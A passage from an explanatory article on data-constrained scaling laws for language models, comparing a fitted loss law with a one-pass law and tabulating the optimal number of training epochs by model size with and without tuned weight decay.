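L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ).

The loss depends mostly on whichever is scarcer, parameters or text, and ρ sets how sharply it shifts from one limit to the other. The one-pass law adds the two terms, so it implies that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size. But in the measurements, the gap in loss between models trained on 100 million and 400 million tokens widened as the models grew. On the 400-million-token runs, which the group left out of that fit, the new law's typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the one-pass law. The new law's fitted floor E is 0.306, about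 a sixth of the floor in the corrected Chinchilla fit. That is implausibly low for web text, so the law is safer for interpolation than for forecasts about much larger corpora.

Even under the best recipe, larger models lose more from having too little unique text, because they can use extra text that a small model lacks the capacity to learn from. The widening gap therefore does not mean that large models overfit, and they no longer end up worse than smaller ones.

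### What remains of the size penalty

A model can be too large for a repeated corpus when training is weakly regularized. Chai and Xiong calculated that, without weight decay, the largest useful model for a corpus of 1 billion tokens has 297 million parameters. With tuned weight decay, however, Xu's group found that models of 1.4 billion parameters performed best at every corpus size they tried, down to 100 million tokens.

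Larger models still need fewer epochs, but the difference is smaller. The table gives the best number of epochs at similar sizes. Kim and Xu tested only epoch counts that were powers of two, so their values are coarse.

| Parameters | Chai and Xiong, no weight decay, 1 billion tokens | Kim and colleagues, tuned decay, 200 million tokens | Xu and colleagues, tuned decay, 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
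| 127–150 million | 15.3 | 16 | 32 |
| 252–300 million | 7.9 | 16 | 16 |
| 511–664 million | 5.8 | 8 | 16 |
| 1–1.4 billion | 4.1 | 8 | 16 |

The models in the last column could repeat their text more times than those in the first, even though they had only a tenth as much. From the smallest size to the largest, the best number of epochs fell almost fourfold without weight decay but only twofold with it.

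The size penalty also returns if developers copy settings from small models. When Kim's group used the best weight decay for 150 million parameters at every size, retuning only the learning rate and epochs, the loss no longer fell steadily as models grew. When they copied the number of epochs instead, the gains from size leveled off much sooner. Both groups found that the best weight decay rises with model size and falls with corpus size. At a fixed ratio of parameters to unique tokens, Kim and colleagues found that the best decay stayed near 0.8 and the best number of epochs near 16.
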